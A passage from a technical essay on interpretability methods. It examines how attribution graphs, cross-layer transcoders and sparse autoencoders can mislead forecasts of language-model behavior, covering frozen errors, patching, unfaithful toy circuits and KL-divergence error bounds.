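Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Models usually make such predictions with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The prediction depends on matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", but the graph shows only edges from "Sally" features to the output and to features that promote the word "Sally". If such edges supplied 90% of the output's input and traced back to the earlier "Sally" without passing through error nodes, the replacement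 score would be 0.9, even though the graph would not show the match.

Such a graph can mislead a forecaster. If the first sentence mentioned "Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob" and the text ended with "Uncle", an induction head would attend to "Bob", but a forecast that kept the old attention pattern would still give "Sally". In another example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has minimal influence on the output in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which would mean the graph understates its influence.

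Explaining an attention pattern in terms of features is possible in principle. Before normalization, the score that an attention head gives to an earlier token is

$$s = x_q^{\top} W x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the activation at the current token, $x_k$ is the activation at the earlier one, and $W$ is a fixed matrix for that head. If each activation is a sum of features plus an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs, one item from each position. In the Sally example, one would expect a large contribution from the pair "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt".

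This has two drawbacks. First, with 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the interesting behavior may also be spread over several heads. Second, reconstruction error enters the score twice. If features accounted for 80% of each activation's contribution and all the terms had the same sign, only 64% of the score would come from pairs of features.

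Later work has begun to add attention attribution. Hanna and colleagues cite Kamath and colleagues (2025), who address its omission with sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model features, has launched a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that traces attention scores and uses Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in CLT-Forge and list attention attribution as the next step, so their replacement score of 0.8 leaves it out, as Anthropic's earlier scores did.

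A sparse replacement for attention will have its own reconstruction errors, so graphs that include it could have lower replacement scores than graphs with frozen attention, even when they explain more of what the model does.

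## Predicting the effect of an intervention when the error is frozen

An attribution graph describes one run of the model, but researchers also use it to predict the effect of changing something inside the model. If "basketball" features supply much of the input to the next word, for instance, turning them down should make that word less likely. Such predictions can be wrong because the local replacement model holds each layer's error constant, while the true errors change after an intervention.

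Suppose an MLP computes $2x$, its transcoder computes $x$, and the input is 3, so the error is 6 − 3 = 3. If an intervention lowers the input to 1, the MLP outputs 2, but the transcoder plus the frozen error gives 1 + 3 = 4.

In general, when the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the local replacement model predicts a change of $\mathrm{TC}(x') - \mathrm{TC}(x)$ in the layer's output. The true change is $\mathrm{MLP}(x') - \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, so the prediction misses by

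$$e(x') - e(x).$$

Freezing the error makes a prediction wrong only to the extent that the intervention would have changed the error. A large error does no harm if it stays the same, and a transcoder with no error on the original prompt can still predict badly if the intervention creates one. For small changes to the MLP's input, the resulting mistake in the prediction depends on how much the transcoder's Jacobian differs from the MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two Jacobians agreed poorly in open Gemma transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely a replacement model's responses to interventions match the original model's.

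### Constrained and iterative patching

To test a graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and observe the effects. This requires care with a CLT, because its features write to many layers. Suppose a feature writes one unit at layer 2 and one at layer 3, and in the original model the layer 2 output causes the layer 3 output. If a researcher removes the unit at layer 2 and lets the model run, the unit at layer 3 disappears too. Subtracting the feature's layer 3 unit as well would count its effect twice.

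Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and fix the MLP outputs there at their values from the undisturbed run, plus the change in what the altered feature writes. They then run the model onward from the last layer of the range. The reconstruction error inside the range therefore stays frozen here too, and only the MLPs after the range can respond.

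In iterative patching, they instead recompute the features at each layer in the range, so that changes at one layer can affect the next.

| | Constrained patching | Iterative patching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs in the range | Original values plus the direct change | Recomputed from the features |
| Indirect effects in the range | Blocked | Included, as the dictionary computes them |
| Main difficulty | Results depend on the last layer chosen | Errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding |

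Whether constrained patching shows an effect can depend on the last layer in the patched range. In the earlier example of "DAG" for "Digital Analytics Group", features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features at layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before the range reaches layer 13 and to shrink as it extends further. A range that covers the intermediate features prevents them from passing the change on.

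### Direct effects are almost certain to appear

In the earlier two-layer example, feature A contributed 1.4 to the pre-activation of feature T. If a researcher sets A to zero while holding attention and the MLP outputs in between fixed, T's pre-activation has to fall by about 1.4. The edge is a product of fixed vectors, and the experiment subtracts the same product, so even a meaningless feature would pass this test. Ameisen and colleagues call such confirmations "nearly forced", and guaranteed when the range ends at the layer where the target feature reads.

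High agreement on single edges is weak evidence for a whole circuit. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on the 40 strongest cross-layer edges in each graph. Each intervention pushed activations along a source feature's direction throughout one turn of a conversation and measured the change in a target feature. The direction of the change matched the sign of the edge almost every time overall, and in at least 95% of cases on every graph. This supports the calculation of the strongest edges, but it does not test chains of several steps.

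Chains provide the more demanding test. If a graph indicates that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but whether C and the word also change depends on the original model's own MLPs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defends intervention tests on these grounds. Its example is a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal state for Texas with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". The test is partly independent of the replacement model, because a replacement that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original.

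Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for an addition problem was a good guide to which part of the answer an intervention would change, but not to which digit would replace the original one. The model completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path lost its activity, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

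### Graph influence and the effect of removing a feature

Case studies can't show how often such predictions succeed, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn, applying constrained patching to the feature's own layer and the next two. They measured how much each later feature changed relative to its original activation. The rank correlation between this change and the graph's influence score was 0.72. Few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

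If both quantities followed a joint normal distribution after a suitable rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.72 would mean that influence scores put two randomly chosen pairs in the right order about 76% of the time. That helps in deciding which features to test first, but it does not give the size of an effect. The test also ignored the direction of effects, because influence scores have no sign, and it left out features that were inactive before the intervention, because it measured change relative to the original activation. Some of the pairs probably involve direct effects that were almost certain to appear, which would raise the correlation.

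Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on the model's output, measuring the KL divergence that removing each feature caused. Influence through all paths predicted this divergence best, followed by direct edges and then the feature's activation strength. Tracing several steps therefore adds information, even though each step introduces some error.

### How the prediction worsens over layers

Another test compares the local replacement model with the original more directly. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same change to both models at a single token, either by altering an upstream feature or by adding a vector to the residual stream. They kept attention patterns fixed in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations without the change from those with it, then compared the resulting differences across the two models.

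One layer later, the predicted and true effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the squared error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the true effect's squared length, whatever the size of the prediction. The predicted size was therefore about right at this point, and most of the error came from the direction. A squared error of 0.4 is substantial, since it corresponds to an error vector 63% as long as the true effect.

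Discrepancies between the predicted and true effects grow because each layer passes its discrepancy on to the next. If each MLP in a chain doubles its input but its transcoder only copies that input, then, ignoring the residual stream, the true effect of a change is twice the predicted effect after one layer and 32 times after five. In the research model, the predicted direction became gradually less accurate over the layers, while the predicted size could become badly wrong.

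Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the predicted effects to have the wrong sizes. Suppose an activation has length 10 and an intervention adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. The new length is about 14.1, so the original model divides by a proportionally larger number. The local replacement model still uses the old divisor, so every input to its later features is 41% too large.

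Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they predicted the direction of an intervention's effects slightly less accurately, and their errors in the size of those effects grew more as the change passed through the layers. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines to CLTs and a lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest ones errors then accumulated slightly faster. A lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee better predictions about interventions, even within one family of dictionaries.

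Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the many successful interventions in Anthropic's case studies, but those interventions were judged by a lower standard. The researchers usually altered a group of related features at once and checked only whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction. They also tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. A prediction about a single intervention at a layer chosen in advance will probably match the result less closely. Keeping attention fixed also removes a source of disagreement present when the model runs normally.

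### Pushing features beyond their natural strength

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so Ameisen and colleagues often had to multiply its activation by a negative number to get a clear effect. In the acronym example they used −1, but suppressing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on "DAG" until they increased the strength to −5. When they added a feature that was absent from the prompt, they often had to set its activation well above its typical range.

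A simple model shows what the need for such factors could imply. Suppose a feature carries a share $s$ of some signal, and the rest lies in reconstruction errors or in features that nobody altered. Multiplying the feature's activation by $M$ cancels the whole signal when

$$Ms + (1-s) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = -\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

Multiplying a feature by −1 cancels the signal if the feature carries half of it, and multiplying by −5 does so if it carries a sixth. The strength needed to cancel the signal would then measure how much of the mechanism the chosen features miss. Ameisen and colleagues likewise suspect that an experiment may capture only part of the mechanism even when the features play the role the graph assigns them.

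The model is too simple to turn a steering factor into a measured share. The "say _A" group has only one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and it affects the output through another group. The output may also change before the whole signal is gone, or stay the same because other parts of the language model compensate.

Setting a feature to zero may leave much of the signal for its labeled concept in place, so predicting the effect of zeroing the feature is different from predicting what happens when the model no longer represents that concept. A successful test at −5 shows that the direction can influence the output, but not how much it contributes at its natural strength. Such a strong push also moves the activations far from those of the original run, and frozen errors are least reliable there.

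### A wrong circuit with no reconstruction error

Better reconstruction would not remove every failure of this kind. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper in the program of the machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates this on a small network that the researchers built by hand. The network has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and outputs 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. It does this in two steps. The first layer has four neurons,

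$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second layer combines them:

$$o = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4-1).$$

If the inputs are (1, −1, 1, −1), then $n_1$ and $n_3$ are 1, the other two neurons are 0, and the output is 1.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of these features each detected one of the four inputs with a positive answer and wrote the final output directly. The other four detected pairs that were equal.

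If we set $n_1$ to zero for the inputs above, the original network computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The CLT still predicts 1, because a first-layer feature has already written that output and the CLT has no second-layer feature to respond to the change. An attribution graph would have no error nodes to indicate the mistake. Separate transcoders for each layer, which also reconstructed the network perfectly, would correctly predict 0, because their second-layer features read the four neurons and the neuron values after the intervention also occur in training when only $c$ and $d$ differ.

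The training objective favors the lookup table because it penalizes active features but adds little penalty when an already active feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty for a JumpReLU CLT depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, while four separate features, each with one such vector, would have a total length of 4. In a TopK CLT, writing to more layers adds no penalty.

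### Objections to the toy circuit

One reader of an early write-up wanted to see inputs on which the CLT's output differs from the network's, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. The reader thought faithfulness matters because of how an explanation generalizes to unfamiliar inputs. One candidate, based on the formulas, is (3, −1, 1, 1). The network outputs 2 for it although $c$ equals $d$, and there is no reason to expect a lookup table built from the 16 training cases to output 2 as well.

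The researchers agreed that the test would be interesting, but they regard faithfulness as a stronger requirement. Two models can both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so their outputs would not show which method each used. The reader answered that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. That standard is enough for predicting answers to new prompts, but predicting the effects of interventions requires faithfulness, because changing an intermediate result would affect the two multiplication methods differently.

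Another reader argued that a single layer could compute the whole function, so a faithful one-layer CLT should be possible and the missing step might not matter. The researchers replied that such a CLT can match the outputs but cannot be faithful to a network that uses two steps. The reader also thought the researchers' example from a real model showed only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the sparsity penalty encourages CLTs to miss such features, and said they were working on more cases.

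They also proposed penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to many layers would no longer lower the penalty. A third reader had tried a penalty of this kind on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. The lower penalty may therefore not be the main cause in real models, although the experiment was informal.

### Memorizing an example the model treats normally

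An ordinary transcoder for a single layer, like one that writes across layers, can get the right outputs from the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. A transcoder normally learns this computation correctly. But when 5% of the training data were copies of one point, $p$, with the value 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and outputs it whole, although the layer itself treats $p$ like any other input.

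Sparsity again favors the shortcut, which reconstructs $p$ with one feature instead of three. In an idealized version, the feature outputs $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$. In the first three coordinates, it turns (1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1) with no error. If an intervention lowers the first coordinate to 0.5, the true output is (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Unless other features become active, the transcoder wrongly predicts that all three coordinates will fall.

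Olah found that penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's removed the memorized feature, though some of the remaining features were still slightly off. Comparing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so the penalty compares their effects on random vectors. A transcoder can sometimes get around the penalty by learning features with large weights that are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable, because superposition probably adds small components to the MLP's Jacobian that don't need explaining. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in it.

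Larger dictionaries predicted interventions slightly worse, possibly because they have more room for memorized features. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on those dictionaries.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits in full. In the same study as the two-step toy circuit, CLTs trained on GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders was spread over the whole model. Both results are consistent with CLTs moving later computation into early features.

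The two kinds of dictionary can also lead to different explanations of the same behavior. Gemma 2 2B completes a passage from the MIT software license with "sell". The per-layer transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs, and reversing them at modest strength made the model predict "selling" instead. The same intervention had a similar effect on an invented license. The researchers found no matching features in the CLT, and its graph suggested that the model had memorized the text. Someone using only the CLT would not have predicted the change in tense. The researchers accept that the model may still have memorized the text, in which case the per-layer transcoders showed intermediate steps that the model did not use.

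*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the results of circuit tracing with a partly known circuit. Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote end years later than the start year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire found features with a related role, but some looked more like entries in a lookup table. One contributed only when the start year was 11, and another only for start years between 6 and 14. The feature with the strongest effect on "18" mostly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the start year.

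This result does not replicate Olah's toy model or establish that the CLT is unfaithful. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, so features for nearby start years were more likely to appear. The method measures each feature's contribution to the output in isolation, and it was designed for the model's own neurons, not for features that write to many layers. Some features responded to a wider range of numbers in ordinary text than in this test. Goodfire also did not alter any of the features. Suppressing the feature for start year 11 and comparing the model's answers for 1711 and 1745 would show whether its role is that narrow.

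## How precise a forecast the measured loss allows

Suppose a researcher splices a dictionary into a model, measures an average KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token on ordinary text, and uses the spliced model to forecast the original's next token. For any event she names, such as the next word being "yes", the two models' probabilities will differ by at most 0.10 on average over such text. This limit soon becomes too loose to be useful as answers get longer, and it does not cover interventions or forecasts that a person makes from feature labels. It has to be calculated from KL divergence, because added loss can be zero even when the probabilities have changed.

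### Who makes the forecast

A researcher can forecast a model's behavior by running the replacement model, reading a pruned attribution graph, or reasoning from a verbal description of the features. A measured KL divergence applies only to forecasts that use the replacement model's output probabilities, computed without adding the reconstruction errors back.

A pruned graph describes one run of the original model and gives no probabilities for a new prompt. A reader who sees "Texas" features supporting the answer "Austin" may expect a different answer for another state, but the replacement model's KL divergence does not measure how often such expectations are right. To find out, a researcher could run the model on new prompts with only the graph's features active. That reduced model would probably have a much higher KL divergence than the full replacement model.

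Describing features in words can lose even more information. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, using the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, and had a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature. Another model, Llama 3 8B, read each description along with a text and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the encoder's output with these predictions and ran the rest of Pythia as usual.

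The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data. Using the descriptions as well raised it to that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15% of the data, about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. A forecaster who ignored the descriptions and assumed that no feature was active would have done nearly as well.

The descriptions failed mainly because they fit too many texts. More than 32,700 features are inactive on each token, so a predictor that wrongly marks 1% of them as active adds about 330 false features to the 32 true ones. Llama wrongly marked around 20%. The test used a small model from 2024 and very short descriptions, so a stronger model with more detailed descriptions might do much better.

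People make similar mistakes when they label features. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had concluded from text examples alone that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Someone using the wrong label would also expect the feature to be active for 7 + 8.

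Even a correct feature label does not support every kind of forecast. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, let a researcher steer sentiment, or play a part in the model's own judgment of sentiment, and each claim needs a different test.

### From KL divergence to an error in probability

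For forecasts that do come from running the replacement model, we can derive the limit in two steps. Let an event be any set of possible next tokens, such as all the words that could begin a refusal. Suppose the original gives the event probability $a$ and the replacement model gives it $b$. Sorting all tokens into two groups, those in the event and the rest, can only lower the KL divergence, so

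$$a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}.$$

The left side is always at least $2(a-b)^2$. To see why, subtract $2(a-b)^2$ from it and differentiate with respect to $b$, which gives

$$(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)} - 4\right).$$

Since $b(1-b)$ is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until $b$ reaches $a$ and rises afterwards, and its lowest value is zero. Combining the two steps gives Pinsker's inequality:

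$$|a-b| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

In a context where the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the replacement model's probability for any next-token event differs from the original model's by at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.10$. If the replacement model gives a refusal a probability of 0.60, the original's probability lies between 0.50 and 0.70. When 0.02 is an average over many contexts, the average error is also at most 0.10, because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average, but the error in a single context can be larger.

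This limit is nearly exact for events with a probability around one half. If the original model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and the replacement model gives it 0.60, the KL divergence is 0.0204 nats. For rare events, the two-group inequality above gives a tighter limit. With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, an event that the replacement model puts at 1% can have a probability of at most 3.6% in the original, and an event it puts at 0.1% can have a probability of at most 1.2%. These errors are small in absolute terms, but a failure forecast at 0.1% could be twelve times as common in the original.

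Forecasts of change are less precise because the prediction can be wrong in each of the two contexts being compared. Suppose a replacement model predicts that adding examples to a prompt makes a certain answer more likely, raising its probability by 0.15. If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats both with and without the examples, the error in the difference can reach 0.20. The true change could then be anywhere from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.35, so the prediction does not establish that the examples make the answer more likely. It would if the KL divergence were below about 0.011 nats in both contexts.

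Errors also add up over longer answers. Let $P$ be the original's probabilities for whole texts of $n$ tokens and $Q$ the replacement model's. The chain rule for KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\Vert\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. At 0.02 nats per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a total of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then allows an error of 1, which is no limit at all. Another bound, $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, always stays below 1, but at 2 nats it still allows an error of 0.93.

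| KL per token (nats) | Largest error for one next-token event | For a change between two contexts | For an event in a 10-token answer | Length at which the limit reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2,000 tokens |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 100 tokens |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 10 tokens |

The last row is close to the figure inferred earlier for a single TopK reconstruction in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The chain rule averages KL divergence over text that the original model writes, but researchers usually measure it on web pages. The value on the model's own answers may be higher or lower.

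### What an average hides

A low average KL divergence still leaves room for large errors on individual tokens. KL divergence is never negative, so an average of 0.02 nats allows up to 2% of tokens to have a divergence of 1 nat or more. At 1 nat, an event can have a probability of 0.90 in the original model and only 0.24 in the replacement model. If a refusal depends on one such token, the replacement model can forecast the refusal badly even though it does well on the other 98%.

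The same arithmetic applies to kinds of text. If questions about drug doses make up 1% of the test text, their average KL divergence could be as high as 2 nats while the overall average stays at 0.02, so the overall average would not usefully limit the error in forecasts about drug doses. Very uneven losses occur in practice. Paulo and Belrose reported medians because some prompts in their experiment had loss differences far above the rest.

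*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) reports a case where the average KL divergence improved but performance on a task got worse. The method fits linear predictors to the original activations and to their reconstructions, and adds a penalty to SAE training for differences between the two sets of predictions. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small after block 8. Each pair had one ordinary SAE and one trained with the extra penalty, with the same starting weights and order of training text.

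He then spliced both SAEs of each pair into the model and compared them on web text and on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence with two names and has to name the person who receives something. The original model is correct on 99.66% of the prompts.

| Pair | KL on web text, relative to the ordinary SAE | Change in task accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
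| 1 | 0.991 | −2.39 |
| 2 | 0.974 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 0.978 | −1.51 |

In all three pairs, the new SAE was closer to the original model on web text but less accurate on the task, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded equality on both measures. The differences are small and come from one layer of an old, small model, but they show that the SAE with the lower average KL divergence is not always the better choice for forecasting a particular behavior.

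The gain was uneven even on the measure Deshpande trained for. When he tested the linear predictors on random targets, the new SAE was clearly better on 67 to 69% of the targets and clearly worse on 9 to 10%.

### Why the loss is not a lower limit either

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on the error, and the actual error can be much smaller. A KL divergence above zero means the models disagree about some event, which may not be the one the forecaster asks about. Suppose the original model gives "big" a probability of 0.5 and "large" 0.1, the replacement model gives them 0.1 and 0.5, and the two agree on everything else. The KL divergence is 0.64 nats, so Pinsker's inequality allows an error of up to 0.57. But if the question is whether the next word will mean "big", both models give 0.6 and the forecast is exactly right.

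A forecaster can also correct regular mistakes. Suppose the replacement model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a certain kind of event whenever the original assigns 0.8. The KL divergence is then at least 0.09 nats in each of these contexts, but a forecaster who has compared the models on other prompts can learn to replace 0.6 with 0.8. Such a correction might help with ScopeSAE, whose reconstructions made the model's predictions too sharp.

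Paulo and Belrose needed such a correction for their verbal descriptions. Llama greatly overestimated how often features were strongly active, and Pythia, when run with these raw predictions, did about as well as a model that had barely begun training. They then rescaled the predictions for each feature so that high and low values occurred as often as they do in the transcoder, which reduced the loss to about that of zeroing the layer. A version that used the empirical distribution did better than zeroing, but they lacked the resources to check whether a larger calibration set would do the same.

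Errors can also cancel. If the replacement model overestimates an answer's probability by 0.08 both with and without added examples, it predicts the effect of the examples exactly. A forecast of how often the model will refuse across 1,000 prompts can also be accurate even if many of the individual forecasts are wrong, as long as the errors in each direction roughly offset each other.

If the original model's behavior is regular enough, a simple rule based on its past answers can predict it better than the replacement model can. The measured loss therefore limits how badly a forecaster who relies on the replacement model can do, but it does not show how well someone could do with the same dictionary or with none.

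### New inputs and interventions

The average KL divergence on test text sets no limit on the divergence for prompts that the text doesn't contain. If no prompt is more than 50 times as common in actual use as in the test, the average in use can be at most 50 times as high, so a test average of 0.02 nats allows up to 1 nat. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT could have no reconstruction error on its training text and still have learned a different function from the model's, with large errors on other inputs.

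Predictions about interventions have the same problem. When a researcher removes a feature, the model computes its output from activations that may never occur on ordinary text, and the measured KL divergence does not include the resulting probabilities. A replacement can mispredict an intervention even when it matches every output of the original model, as the CLT for the hand-built network described earlier did when a neuron was set to zero.

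To bound the error of a forecast about interventions, a researcher has to apply the same interventions to both models and measure the KL divergence between the results. The measurement covers only the kinds of intervention sampled, so a test that sets single features to zero does not cover raising several features to five times their normal strength.

### Proofs that assume the worst

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including those nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use explanations of a model to prove that it performs well. Their model was a very small transformer, with one attention head and no MLP, that had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained it 151 times with different random seeds, and the models were correct on 99.92% of sequences on average.

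These models work by attending much more to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to. A proof based on this explanation can avoid running the model on all 16.8 million sequences. Gross and colleagues proved, for instance, that if the model is correct on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the full sequences related to them.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
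|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is incomplete. For each part of the model that the explanation leaves out, the proof must assume the values that would hurt accuracy most. A local replacement model instead sets its reconstruction errors to the values they actually had.

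Worst-case bounds become much too loose when errors combine. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a sum of 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine the attention scores. The error in each matrix was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors do not build up across layers.

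This is a serious obstacle for replacement models, whose errors pass through many layers and nonlinear steps that the toy model did not have. A closer fit between model and explanation does help, since it gave tighter guarantees among proofs of equal length. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about how errors typically combine. A forecaster would then have a well-supported estimate instead of a guarantee.

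### A certificate based on held-out text

Statistical guarantees are easier to get because they cover only an average over text like the test text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived one for SAEs. They first record which features are active on a calibration text, then splice in the SAE with only those features allowed. On separate test text, they use the inequality

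$$L_{orig} \le L_{SAE} + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta.$$

Here $L_{SAE}$ is the loss of the spliced model, and $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model spliced with the full dictionary. $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration text, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The terms are estimated on the test text, with an added margin for sampling error that shrinks as the test text grows.

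They call the certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The results for this model varied greatly between layers:

| Layer with the SAE | Loss of the spliced model (bits) | KL divergence (nats) | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.7 | 4.1 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.77 | 67% |

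The certificates for layers 4 to 16 would stay vacuous however much test text was used. At layer 30, the certificate with 10,000 test sequences was 7.9 bits, while the original model's loss was 5.3 bits. The SAEs at later layers introduced less error, and the remaining layers amplified it less. The results for GPT-2 small did not depend as strongly on the layer, so the pattern may come from these particular SAEs.

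A non-vacuous certificate is a weak basis for forecasting. With 450,000 test sequences, even a stricter version of the certificate was non-vacuous at layer 20, where the spliced model's most likely token matched the original's only 36% of the time. The KL divergence there was 2.7 nats, too large for Pinsker's inequality to limit the error in an event's probability. At layer 30, the inequality still allows that error to be as much as 0.62. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests was 4 to 9 percentage points lower with the SAE at layer 30 than without it.

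Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss, about 5.5 bits. The certificate is meant to show whether the reconstruction preserves enough information to draw conclusions about the original model. It limits the average loss but does not limit the probability of a single event.

It also depends on several assumptions:

- The test inputs must be independent samples from the same source. Here they were 32-token pieces of English web text. When the researchers used random tokens instead, the certificates for all three models they tested became vacuous.
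- The loss has to have a maximum. They therefore mixed each model's probabilities half and half with a uniform guess, which adds nearly 1 bit for likely tokens and caps the loss at about 18 bits.
- They kept only 64 active features per token, although the Llama SAE was built to use 192. This probably accounts for part of the damage, since at layer 30 the certificate became non-vacuous with about a fifth as much test text when they kept 128.

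### Reporting an error bar

A forecaster can apply the same kind of statistics directly to the event, without going through KL divergence. For each test prompt, she runs both models and records the absolute difference between their probabilities for the event. Because this difference always lies between 0 and 1, with $N$ independent prompts the true average error is, with 95% confidence, at most the measured average plus $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2N)}$. If the measured average is 0.03 on 1,000 prompts, the true average is at most about 0.07 at that confidence level.

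An error bar for a single new prompt should use a high percentile of the measured errors instead of their average. Suppose a researcher measures the error on 99 prompts. If the new prompt comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that its error will be no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99, so that value can serve as the error bar. The 95% applies to the source as a whole, and the chance may be lower for some kinds of prompt.

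The following checklist covers what a reader needs to interpret such an error bar:

1. State whether the forecast comes from a running replacement model, a graph or a verbal description. For a replacement model, list the layers it replaces and confirm that the test left out the reconstruction errors.
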